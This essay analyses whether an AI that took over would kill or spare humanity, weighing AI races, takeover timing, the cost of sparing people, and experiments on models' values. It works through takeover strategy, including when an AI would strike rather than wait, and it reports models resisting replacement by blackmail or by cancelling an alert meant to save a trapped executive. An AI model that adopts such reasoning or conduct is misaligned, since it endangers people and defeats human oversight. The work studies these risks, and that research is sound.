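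A further objection is that the AI would not need to kill people to stop them building a superintelligence. It could destroy their modern technology and leave them alone. The commenter who raised this acknowledged that most people could die anyway, because they depend on global supply chains for food and medicine. Some communities would survive, though, and humanity would avoid extinction as long as they did.

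### Races between AIs

Christiano thinks a war between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because each day of delay would hurt an AI at war far more than an AI with no competitors.

Suppose two AIs control equal industries that double in size every *T* months, and one of them pauses for *d* months to protect people while the other keeps growing. If the industries then grow at the same rate, the one that paused will have a share of the total equal to

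1 / (1 + 2^(d/T)).

AI 2027 puts the doubling time of an independent robot economy at about a year, and suggests that later ones might double in a few weeks. If two AIs had equal shares and only one paused for a month, its share would fall from 50 per cent to 48.6 per cent with yearly doubling, or to a third with monthly doubling. If the larger AI could then conquer the smaller one, the AI that paused might lose everything. If both paused for the same month, neither would lose ground to the other, and Greenblatt estimates that together they would give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Both might prefer that outcome but fail to reach it if neither could trust the other to wait.

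Whether AIs could make such an agreement therefore matters, but it would protect people only if at least one party cared enough about people's survival to ask for it. One commenter on Soares's post suggests that AIs could divide the universe between them and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another notes that colonial powers constantly fought each other while they subdued other peoples, and expects the AIs to cooperate against humans and eventually settle their own quarrel. In AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs avoid a war by designing a joint successor that serves both of them. Neither cares about people, so the deal ends the race without protecting anyone.

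Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would make any race or fight over resources short. Christiano takes drawn-out conflict more seriously, which partly explains their disagreement about why people would die. If Soares is right, an AI that cared slightly about people would soon be free to act on that concern, though he doesn't expect it to care about them in a way that would keep them alive.

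Competition also weakens the argument that an AI would take over patiently. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes points out that an AI might accept a riskier plan if it feared that another AI with different goals would move first. Suppose an AI would have a 60 per cent chance of success if it struck now, killing many people, and a 95 per cent chance if it built up power quietly for two years. It should wait if it has no rivals, but strike now if the chance that someone else would act first in those two years is more than about 37 per cent. The commenter adds that AIs faithfully serving rival groups of humans would face the same pressure.

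### Failed attempts

The argument from patience also depends on the AI judging its own strength correctly. Some AIs would misjudge it, or would gamble because their developers were about to replace them. Greenblatt counts the deaths these AIs would cause as deaths on the path to takeover, even though the AI that eventually succeeded might not kill anyone.

Greenblatt expects more such deaths if many AIs escape human control, because their situations would differ and mass death might suit one of them even if it suited none of the others. A critic replies that the risk depends on how strong the leading AI is, since any AI that still had to fear people would benefit from their deaths. Greenblatt's point holds if AIs differ in their prospects, as human plotters do, because a desperate AI could then do damage that more patient ones would avoid.

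*How Coups Escalate to Civil War* (De Bruin, 2016) reports that about a quarter of civil wars begin with splits in the security forces after a failed coup. Most coup attempts do not lead to civil war, but escalation is more likely when rulers keep a separate armed force to balance the army, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of De Bruin's later book. Other AIs might play a similar part in an AI takeover. They could stop an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded, but they could also turn a quick seizure of power into a long war that endangers people.

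A failed attempt could also warn people while they could still respond. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks that in many worlds where an AI becomes all-powerful, a weaker one would first have tried and failed to eradicate humanity. Greenblatt notes that measures that could not prevent a takeover in the long run might still reduce deaths from earlier attempts.

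## Small goodwill and the low cost of survival

Once people no longer threaten an AI, it gains nothing by letting them die except the resources it would have used to keep them alive. Christiano puts that amount at between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources the AI could ever have. If he is right, an AI would need only small goodwill to spare people, meaning enough concern for them to use about that much on their survival. It would not have to share human values. An AI with no concern for people would still kill them, for the reasons Soares gives. The dispute is about how likely an AI is to have this small amount of concern and whether it would act on it.

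### What an AI would give up

The resources at stake are the cosmic endowment, all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the reachable region contains about 20 billion galaxies, which hold between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Supporting humanity would take a tiny fraction of this, since an AI that gave people the Sun for ever would lose at most one star in 10²¹.

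Waiting costs far more than upkeep. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so every year some distant galaxies pass beyond the range of anything that could set out from Earth, even at the speed of light. The region still within range is a sphere 16.5 billion light years in radius, and the radius shrinks by about one light year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the region that an AI loses by waiting a year is about

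3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Ord rounds the share of the cosmic endowment lost with each year of delay to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies. A month's delay would lose about 15 trillionths. In his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt guesses that keeping people physically alive would delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, with a loss of well under a billionth. His arithmetic holds comfortably, because it would take a delay of five and a half years to lose a billionth and about two days to lose a trillionth.

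Greenblatt compares three ways of sparing people. The most generous is to leave Earth intact, which means moving industry into space before its heat and pollution ruin the planet. He thinks this would delay an AI by less than three years and probably by less than one. A less demanding way is to let industry grow on Earth until the AI can build shelters, pause while it brings everyone inside, and then carry on, boiling the oceans if necessary. The least demanding is to scan people's brains and run them as uploads, which he thinks might take a trillionth of the AI's resources or less.

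| Way of sparing people | Delay | Share of the cosmic endowment lost | Stars lost (low estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Earth intact | 1 year | 180 trillionths | 180 billion |
| Moving people into shelters | 1 month | 15 trillionths | 15 billion |
| Uploading people | 2 days | 1 trillionth | 1 billion |

The delay for uploads is derived from Greenblatt's trillionth. A commenter was surprised that uploading people would not require a vastly smaller sacrifice from the AI than keeping their bodies alive. Greenblatt answered that in both cases the AI mainly loses the time it takes to round people up. Giving them even a whole star to live around would add almost nothing to that loss. An AI that cared just enough to upload people would therefore need to care only about 15 times as much to keep them alive in shelters.

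The shares depend on the standard model of cosmology and on the AI being patient and valuing every galaxy equally, whenever it gets there. They hardly depend on how fast its spacecraft fly, since Ord finds nearly the same proportional losses at any speed from 2 per cent of the speed of light upwards. The length of the delay is much less certain than the loss from each year of it, because nobody has designed the shelters or knows how fast AI-run industry would grow. Faster growth may not increase the total loss, though. Christiano thinks that if technology advanced as explosively as MIRI's writers expect, the delay would be hours or days.

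Ord sees no reason for a civilisation to rush into launching spacecraft. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes the spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion, or raises the chance of a successful launch by as much. A patient AI would likewise accept a short delay for almost any benefit, so whether it would wait in order to spare people depends on whether it counts their survival as a benefit at all.

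### Why an AI might care a little

A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100. Christiano points out that people would spend far more than this on many things that matter little to them. They protect landscapes they will never visit, avoid killing strangers, and show respect to gods they are fairly sure do not exist. His argument that AIs would probably have similar small concerns can be set out in five steps:

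1. Sparing people would cost a dominant AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources.
2. A mind that comes out of a messy process of selection, as human minds did, tends to have many loosely connected desires instead of one simple goal.
3. The more such desires a mind has, the likelier it is that at least one of them favours the weaker beings it deals with.
4. Training puts almost no pressure against so small a desire, because acting on it costs almost nothing.
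5. An AI therefore has a good chance of caring enough to spare people, unless a war or a stronger desire gets in the way.

The third step is about probability. Suppose an AI has *n* separate desires of equal weight, and each has an independent chance *p* of favouring weaker beings. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an AI has a thousand desires, each with a one in a thousand chance of favouring weaker beings, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. A single desire would carry a thousandth of the total weight, far more than small goodwill requires. But the result depends heavily on the desires being independent. If training shapes them together, so that either all of them favour weaker beings or none does, the chance falls back to one in a thousand.

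By "kindness", Christiano means the share of its resources that an agent would devote to helping weaker beings get what they want. He argues that people are kind to cows because they care slightly about what happens to actual cows and would not kill them for an arbitrarily small gain. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on the wishes of weak creatures. One critic objects that people spend vastly more on eating animals than on protecting them, so a kind impulse of that size can easily lose to other desires. This is true, but people gain a great deal from eating cows, whereas an AI that had already secured its power would gain almost nothing by killing people. The argument therefore depends heavily on its first step, that keeping people alive would take few of the AI's resources.

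Some features of AI training make kindness more likely than it would be in an arbitrary mind. Developers train language models to imitate human writing, much of it by and about kind people. Users then expect the models to be considerate and approve when they are. A model trained on human text also already has a concept of kindness that training can strengthen, whereas early humans had no concept of a gene that natural selection could use to make them care about spreading their genes. Christiano thinks the evidence might justify putting the chance that an AI cares even a little about humans as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10 per cent.

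Christiano understands Yudkowsky to answer that human kindness arose from a set of accidents. Our ancestors traded favours, could not track exactly who was related to whom, and used their own feelings to guess what others felt. Aliens might have gone through something similar, but an AI would not. Christiano thinks the length of this list counts against Yudkowsky. A single strange cause might make humans a freak case, but if ten causes each add a little, a mind with a different history would probably have other causes that also added up to something. He does find one argument for a difference between humans and AIs compelling. Evolution shaped human desires while humans were fairly unintelligent, and it had little time to correct those desires afterwards, but developers keep training AIs as they become more capable. If kind behaviour were a serious handicap in that training, it would eventually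 disappear.

An AI might also spare people without any interest in humans in particular. Greenblatt asks readers to imagine that humanity keeps control of its future and meets aliens who want to go on living on their own planet. He doubts that people would do anything to them that the aliens considered as bad as death, even if the planet would be useful. A general respect for the wishes of existing intelligent beings would protect them. The simplest way for an AI to show such respect would require hardly any understanding of people. It could draw a boundary around Earth or a shelter, supply it with a fixed amount of energy, and leave the inhabitants to run it.

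That respect has limits even among humans. A critic of Greenblatt imagines a planet whose inhabitants sincerely want to build a machine that will turn everyone, including their children, into paperclips. Many people would want to stop them by force. Another critic expects a mind to lose this respect for existing beings as it reflects, because there is no obvious reason to favour creatures that happen to be alive now over better ones that could replace them. Christiano doubts that people would lose 99 per cent of their kindness this way, however long they reflected, and he thinks the willingness to replace everyone is peculiar to utilitarians. If he is wrong, then humans, his only example of intelligent minds, are much weaker evidence that AIs would keep some kindness.

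### A fixed amount or a fixed share

A slight preference does not always lead to a small share of spending. One of Greenblatt's critics illustrates this with a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. The shopper buys peaches every time, unless they become dull, rather than spending 1 per cent of the money on apples. In the same way, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them and still let them die, because its actual choice is between people and 15 billion stars, and it might always prefer the stars.

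The difference depends on how the AI's valuation of people compares with its total wealth. Let *R* be everything the AI could gain, *c* the share of it that sparing people costs, and *s* a number that is 1 if the AI spares them and 0 if it does not. Suppose first that the AI values survival at a fixed amount *v* and values resources in proportion to their quantity:

U = R(1 − cs) + vs.

The AI spares people only if *v* is greater than *cR*. The richer it expects to become, the more it gives up by sparing them, so a preference strong enough to make an AI confined to Earth spare people might be too weak once the AI can reach other galaxies.

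Now suppose that each doubling of resources is worth the same to the AI, however much it already has, and that *g* measures its concern for people on that scale:

U = ln(R(1 − cs)) + gs.

The AI spares people if *g* is greater than −ln(1 − c), which is almost exactly *c* when *c* is small. This condition doesn't depend on *R*, so an AI like this would give up a trillionth of its resources whether it owned one planet or 20 billion galaxies. Christiano's argument requires an AI that is of this kind or behaves like it.

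A reader's reply to the Redwood Research notes confuses an AI's willingness to leave people the Sun with its willingness to slow its industry to keep them alive. The reader imagines an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses, and assumes it would slow down. Killing 8 billion people would be as bad for this AI as losing 8 million stars, so it would readily leave people the Sun. But a month's delay would lose it at least 15 billion stars, nearly 2,000 times as many. At Ord's rate of loss, it would wait only about 23 minutes, and people would survive only if it could protect them in that time.

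Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means a willingness to spend a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources even after finding out how rich one is, not the shopper's kind of preference. He thinks this is a natural way for a mind to care. He says that even people with fairly utilitarian views would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would behave like the shopper, since it would have no reason to favour the particular matter that people are made of.

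This answers the charge of a fallacy, but it leaves open how likely each kind of caring is. Greenblatt's human example is weaker than it looks, because most people who refused the galaxy would be refusing to commit murder rather than setting aside a small budget for the victims. An AI that treated killing as forbidden would protect people for the same reason, whatever the galaxy was worth. The critic thinks that spending by shares is a good model of people, and of minds made up of several smaller agents that share control, but a poor model of the agents that reinforcement learning typically produces. Much may depend on how an advanced AI settles conflicts between its desires. If it settles them by something like bargaining, a minor desire can be satisfied when that takes few resources. If it ranks every outcome on a single scale, it pursues the largest gain, even if that leaves the minor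 desire unmet.

The same critic suspects that a slight preference would weaken further in any plan with many stages. Suppose an AI chooses somewhat randomly and has a one in ten chance of leaving Earth alone each time it decides. If it has to decide ten times and isn't bound by its earlier choices, the chance that Earth survives is one in ten billion. But an AI able to take over the world could probably commit itself to a decision and avoid this problem.

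People would be safer if the AI's main desires could be satisfied, because it would then gain little from the last few billion stars. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 proposal, gives some reason to think this is possible. It argues that developers might need very few resources to satisfy many of the unintended motives that training produces, such as a wish for a high score from whatever system grades the AI's work. But the proposal concerns AIs that developers can still control, and it warns that satisfying these desires could leave any ambitious ones guiding the AI's behavior. The same would be true after a takeover, when an AI could easily give itself every score it wanted.

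### Whether a little care is as hard as full alignment

Yudkowsky and Soares think the argument fails before the size of the concern comes into it. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they distinguish an AI that has picked up a few human-like values from an AI that has all human values at a low weight. Suppose *H* is a complete and accurate measure of how well things go for people, *A* is everything else the AI wants, and *ε* is a tiny number. Small goodwill might then seem to mean an AI that maximises

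A + εH.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect something more like A + εH′, where *H′* resembles *H* only in some respects. If developers knew how to put *H* itself into an AI, they could presumably give it a large weight and solve the problem. Getting *H* right is the hard part, so making an AI care a little in the right way would be almost as hard as making it care completely.

Yudkowsky and Soares give several reasons why *H′* would not be good enough. An AI might want "free people getting what they want" and interpret it as granting every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might count nematodes as people and devote its budget to them, since they are the most numerous animals. Its other desires might lead it to alter humans before keeping them, just as people who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive. Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that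 a small concern for people would survive once the AI began to examine and modify itself. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of the supplement, they say that survival is possible but that it is overwhelmingly more likely that everyone dies. They compare the book's title to a warning shouted at a friend who is about to drink poison, whom a brilliant doctor might conceivably save but leave paralysed.

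Christiano's main answer is that survival requires much less than a good future. Someone trying to help a group of creatures will usually notice if they hate the help, and will then try something else. He thinks an AI could notice that people do not want to die without first working out what they would want if they were wiser and better informed, which is roughly what *H* would contain. Very few versions of *H′* might lead to a flourishing civilisation, but a fairly large number might stop an AI from killing people. After a long exchange with Christiano, Soares moved somewhat towards the view that an AI with arbitrary values would warp existing people in some direction it preferred instead of killing them. He was also unsure whether his confidence that people would die was above 90 per cent.

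The argument from *H* also leaves out how much weight the AI gives *H′*. At full weight, *H′* decides what happens to every galaxy, so any flaw in it could ruin the whole future. At a weight of a billionth, it only has to stop the AI from killing people when the AI would gain almost nothing by it, and a crude version could do that. This would explain how a little care could be common even though full alignment is very hard. People evolved to be somewhat kind without anyone designing them to be, but nobody would trust the average person's kindness to govern the universe. A commenter asked Greenblatt whether alignment would be easy if AIs naturally cared a little, since developers could amplify that care. It might not be, because they would amplify its flaws too.

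An AI might also show restraint because of motives that bear little resemblance to human ones. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's rules and virtues need not match human concepts as long as they produce safe behaviour in every dangerous situation the AI actually meets. The essay is about preventing takeover, which is a harder test that the AI's motives would already have failed. Some of them might still hold after a takeover. An AI could be willing to deceive its developers and seize their data centres but unwilling to kill, as many human criminals are. The essay acknowledges that an AI with long-term goals may look for the nearest plan its rules do not forbid, a familiar weakness of such rules. An AI that would never kill anyone directly might still build factories until their heat killed people.

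In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that developers might design a superintelligence to be humble, cautious and multilateral. He agrees that superintelligence carries a significant risk of extinction but doesn't share their near-certainty. If a takeover happened anyway, the design would have failed in at least some respects, but the AI's caution alone could be enough to save people. Extinction is irreversible, while a month's delay would lose the AI 15 trillionths of the cosmic endowment. The delay would be worthwhile if the AI had even a one in 60 billion chance of later valuing people as highly as everything else it could do with the whole endowment. But by the same reasoning, it would have grounds to preserve anything else with a similar chance of turning out to matter, and some of those things might need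 the space that people occupy.

### What could defeat small goodwill

Greenblatt thinks it about 85 per cent likely that an AI which took over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cared about them or because other parties would compensate it for doing so. He puts the chance that its own concern would be enough at roughly half. He gives about a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not prevent mass death from industrial growth. The chance that the motive exists and prevents those deaths is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or 68 per cent, which he rounds to about 70. He says these are guesses, but his reasons for the 20 per cent are fairly specific.

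The figures for delay assume a patient AI, one that cares as much about a galaxy it will reach in 10 billion years as about one it could use tomorrow. If it instead valued everything 1 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it about 0.08 per cent of all the value it expects, some 55 million times what a patient AI would lose. To keep the loss from a month's delay below a billionth, an AI would have to discount the future by less than about one part in 80 million a year. Some AIs may be that patient, since many possible goals have nothing to do with time, but impatience too slight to notice in a person would be enough to outweigh small goodwill.

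Greenblatt adds that impatience makes most kinds of takeover less likely. An impatient AI would place much less value on gains it had to wait for, and it would have more reason to accept whatever people offered it now. So the AIs that take over may be more patient than AIs in general. This effect is weaker if takeover is quick, because even a fairly impatient AI might then think it worth the wait.

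A race between AIs gives each of them another reason not to delay. Even if industry only doubled every year, an AI that paused for a month while an equal rival kept growing would lose nearly 3 per cent of its final share. No AI with small goodwill would accept that loss unless its rivals agreed to pause too.

Competition could also remove small goodwill before the AIs reached such an agreement. If AIs build successors, which build successors of their own, those best at seizing resources will multiply fastest. Over many generations, concern for people might disappear because it does nothing to help an AI multiply. Greenblatt replies that an AI that cares about people can also see that it needs power first, so it can compete as hard as any other AI and act on its concern once it is secure. A small concern would also slow an AI very little. If it made an AI grow a billionth more slowly in each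 doubling, the AI would be only about three parts in a hundred million smaller after the 44 doublings that separate humanity's present energy use from the whole output of the Sun. The danger is greater if people need protecting while the AIs are still competing, because shelters have to be ready before the planet becomes uninhabitable, and an AI that waits until it is secure may be too late.

Other small desires could also cancel an AI's small goodwill toward people. Christiano argues that when so little is at stake, even a tiny preference in either direction will outweigh the resources an AI could gain, so a slight dislike of people would matter as much as a slight fondness for them. One of Greenblatt's critics lists other things an AI might want to do with Earth, such as making it beautiful or filling it with as many intelligent beings as possible, and asks why a concern for living people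 should win. Greenblatt takes this possibility seriously, but he replies that an AI could usually move people somewhere else first using few resources, so most of these desires would endanger the planet more than its inhabitants. He puts the chance that AIs would drive humanity extinct out of a specific wish to kill people, or to do something equivalent to them, at only about 4 per cent. He expects that most AIs, on reflection, would want something less specific than a particular fate for the people now alive.

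The remaining danger is that an AI might care about people but never get round to saving them. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are very bad at pursuing extremely small priorities unrelated to their other work. A billionth of an 80,000-hour career is about 0.3 seconds, and a trillionth is about 0.3 milliseconds. Nobody can do anything useful in that time, so in practice a person's smallest concerns get nothing unless somebody else takes them on as a job. An AI running a vast industrial expansion could do better by permanently assigning a few copies of itself to saving people, and those copies could plan the work in advance. Greenblatt thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would understand that it had this concern and still fail to act on it.

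He also gives a 30 per cent chance that an AI would have much more than small goodwill and would spend over a thousandth of its resources on keeping people alive. He thinks this would probably overcome the obstacles to survival, though it lowers his 20 per cent estimate only to about 15 per cent. A thousandth would be ample for a patient AI without rivals, since at Ord's rate it would cover a delay of more than 5 million years. It would not be enough for a month's pause in an evenly matched race, which would take nearly 30 times as much.

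## How current AI models weigh human lives in experiments

Christiano and Greenblatt estimated how likely an AI is to care a little about people, but they were guessing about systems that nobody has built. Researchers can experiment on existing models, and since 2025 several groups have looked for signs that training leaves a model with some concern for people, no concern, or hostility towards them.

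### Choosing between lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of short descriptions of states of the world and asked which they preferred. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The roughly 500 descriptions ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating Earth. In one question, a model had to choose between saving OpenAI's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from permanent deletion and saving a child from a terminal illness.

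The researchers asked each question in both orders and used the answers to estimate the utility of each outcome, meaning how strongly the model favoured it. In their method, the chance that a model picks outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² measures how much that utility varies between answers, and Φ converts the result into a probability. A model's preferences are coherent if one set of utilities predicts nearly all its choices. This worked better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a loop in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x.

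To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people in each outcome and fitted a curve for each nationality,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives. They could then work out how many people from one country had the same utility as one person from another. GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, but most of them also ranked outcomes lower if they gave an AI power through physical force.

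The ten-to-one figure is fragile, partly because of the logarithm. If two countries have the same *a* and their values of *b* differ by Δb, the exchange rate is e^(Δb/a). A gap of 2.3*a* gives a rate of ten to one. If *a*, the model's sensitivity to the number of lives, were half as large, the same gap would give a rate of a hundred to one. An extreme rate can therefore result from low sensitivity to the number of lives rather than a strong preference for one nationality.

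The results also depend on how the question is worded. A critic who reran the published code suspected that GPT-4o was comparing two pieces of news rather than choosing who would live. When he reworded each option to also state who would die, the rate fell from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. He also found that a smaller version of GPT-4o valued years of healthy life much more when the recipient was "you" rather than "an AI assistant", so some of the apparent selfishness may come from the ambiguity of "you".

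Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that answer for every pair of countries. GPT-4o may still have an underlying preference, because a model trained to treat people equally might give the neutral answer whenever it can. Mazeika and colleagues similarly note that a model may deny a bias if someone asks about it directly. But the result makes it hard to assume that the forced choices show the model's real values and the neutral answers hide them.

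Whether people would survive a takeover depends less on how a model ranks nationalities than on whether it gives people any weight at all. The models in these experiments did, and the researchers report that they ranked saving lives above nearly all the sums of money on offer.

### Whether stated preferences guide behaviour

A model's preference for keeping people alive would not protect anyone if it appeared only in answers to questionnaires. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences stay consistent when an outcome changes slightly. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same alternative.

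Across 16 model configurations, the models kept the full order in only 59.5 per cent of these tests on average. The best result was 80.1 per cent, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 when it reasoned before answering. The test is strict, since a single dip among the seven versions counts as a failure, and the models' choices mostly moved in the right direction. Even so, the models contradicted themselves, because they agreed with the intended order 97 per cent of the time when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly. They were most consistent on outcomes about life and species, keeping the order in 68 per cent of tests without reasoning and 89 per cent with it, compared with 38 and 39 per cent on personal freedom.

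Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect their behaviour. They first measured the preferences of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, with forced choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for some outcome, such as saving people of a particular nationality from terminal illness. Other models judged pairs of entries without knowing the prize. The table shows how often the judges preferred the entry written under the first condition, excluding ties.

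| Comparison | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Strong instruction to try hard, against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, against "a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Prize the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Harmful cause, against no cause at all | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when told to try harder, but offering them a prize they claimed to prefer made no detectable difference, even when the prize was saving 1,000 lives. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences models state in forced choices do not motivate them the way desires motivate people. This result equally weakens the evidence for bias and the evidence for concern for human lives, since both rely on such stated preferences.

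This result concerns only writing quality, and the models had little reason to believe that the sponsor was real. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most capable models. The models did respond to one kind of prize, writing worse when winning would fund something harmful. That might reflect a weak aversion to harm, or a habit from training that such requests trigger.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. It ranks prominent people, companies and countries using forced choices, such as which of two people the model cares about more. Such a ranking would look the same whether a model cared a lot about everyone on the list or hardly at all, so it doesn't show how much the model cares about people, which is what would matter after a takeover.

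### Hostility from narrow training

The clearest evidence that training can produce hostility by accident comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 examples of code. In each example, a user asked for help and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. The examples contained nothing about AI, power or the value of human life.

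The researchers then asked the model about other subjects. It sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. On eight questions they had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none of the original model's. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the figure was about 6 per cent. In a control experiment, the replies contained the same flawed code, but the users said they wanted it for a computer security class. That model showed no such hostility. The harm evidently came from what the examples implied about the writer's intentions, not from the code.

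*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews later studies that got similar results by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The effect appeared in three families of models, and changing only a tiny part of the network was sometimes enough to cause it. The models could still refuse openly harmful requests, so the training had not simply removed their safeguards.

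One explanation is that a language model learns from its training text to write as many kinds of character, including villains, and that narrow training can make one of them more prominent. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o associated with morally dubious characters, which grew stronger after harmful fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answers to particular questions would become. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong run that kept the model better aligned in general while teaching it the narrow task equally well.

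This work complicates Christiano's argument that training on human writing makes kindness more likely. A model trained this way learns the concept of kindness but also that of a machine that despises people, and a developer might strengthen the wrong concept without noticing.

The hostile answers may not mean much. Most of the model's replies remained normal, and a sentence about enslaving humanity may be closer to an imitation of science fiction than to a plan. But that difference might matter less than it seems if an AI with real power kept behaving like the fictional one.

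### Letting a person die

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI company Anthropic, tested how 16 models from several developers would act as assistants with access to a fictional firm's systems. Each model received information that the firm planned to replace it, or that the firm's new direction conflicted with the model's assigned goal. In some scenarios, the only obvious way to prevent the replacement or protect the goal was to harm someone.

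In the most extreme experiment, the executive behind the decision was trapped in a server room where the oxygen and temperature had reached lethal levels. An emergency alert would bring help unless the model cancelled it. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. Across these experiments, models often acknowledged in their written reasoning that their actions were wrong and went ahead because of their goal or the threat of replacement.

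Anthropic described this scenario as extremely contrived. The scenario gave the model few other options and placed the relevant facts where the model would see them, so a model might have treated the situation as a story in which it was supposed to act. In a companion scenario, in which models could blackmail an executive, Claude Opus 4 did so in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was probably being tested. These figures suggest that some tests may make models look safer than they are. But a model that says a situation seems real may still be playing a part, so the figures don't show what it would do outside a test.

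Taken at face value, the behaviour resembles that of the AI that kills people to improve its chance of winning. The models put their goal or their continued operation ahead of one person's life, but showed little sign of aiming for the person's death. OpenAI's agents also caused harm without hostility when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

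### What carries over to a superintelligence

These experiments make it less plausible that a trained model must be completely indifferent to people in everything it does. They also show that hostility can arise without anyone intending it. Both findings would be relevant if developers built a superintelligence by similar methods, but they are much weaker evidence of how an AI would behave after a takeover than of what training can produce.

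One problem with the experiments is that they test the wrong trade-off. An AI's slight goodwill would protect people only if it gave up almost nothing by sparing them, but in the server-room scenario the model could spare the executive only by accepting its own replacement. An AI might let someone die to avoid being replaced and still protect humanity when it had nothing to fear and almost nothing to gain from harming people. A more relevant test would make the model choose between people's lives and a trivial benefit, in a situation it believed was real.

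Good behaviour is also weak evidence that an AI has lasting concern for people, because developers train models to express concern. To use invented figures, suppose there is an even chance that an AI has lasting concern. Suppose it would give a kind answer 99 per cent of the time if it did, and 95 per cent of the time if it didn't. A kind answer would raise the probability of lasting concern only from 50 to 51 per cent, while an unkind one would lower it to about 17 per cent.

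The numbers that Mazeika and colleagues fitted are also hard to apply to a takeover. In their curves, the value of wellbeing, including GPT-4o's own, rises with the logarithm of the amount. An AI that valued its gains this way would be willing to give up a fixed share of them for people, as the small-goodwill argument requires. But a curve fitted to answers about years of healthy life may not show how an AI would value billions of galaxies.

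These experiments come closest to testing reflection when they compare models that answer immediately with models that reason first. In tests by Ajayi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 kept the order of outcomes about life and species 56 per cent of the time without reasoning and 90 per cent with it. Mazeika's team also reported that reasoning brought the exchange rates between lives much closer to one, meaning that the models valued lives more equally. These results are mildly encouraging, but a model that reasons about a question still uses the values it got from training. None of these experiments let a model decide whether to keep those values, which is when Yudkowsky and Soares expect a small concern for people to disappear.

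## Whether humans would have anything to trade

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if it profited from them. People could work for it, sell it things or agree to stay out of its way, and in return it would leave them enough to live on. This would work only if people had something that the AI could not get more easily by making or seizing it, which depends on how powerful the AI is.

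*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) sorts AIs into three levels of power. People can reliably control a low-power AI, whatever it wants. A moderate-power AI has roughly human abilities, give or take a wide margin, and might lose an all-out conflict. A high-power AI could reliably overpower humanity. As a group, AIs that have completed a takeover are at the high level, so an argument that holds only for moderate-power AIs could make a takeover less likely but could not protect anyone after one.

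### Comparative advantage

A superintelligence would probably be better than people at every kind of work, but that alone would not make trade pointless. The law of comparative advantage, associated with David Ricardo, shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, as long as their relative strengths differ. Yudkowsky illustrates this in MIRI's essay on sunlight with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

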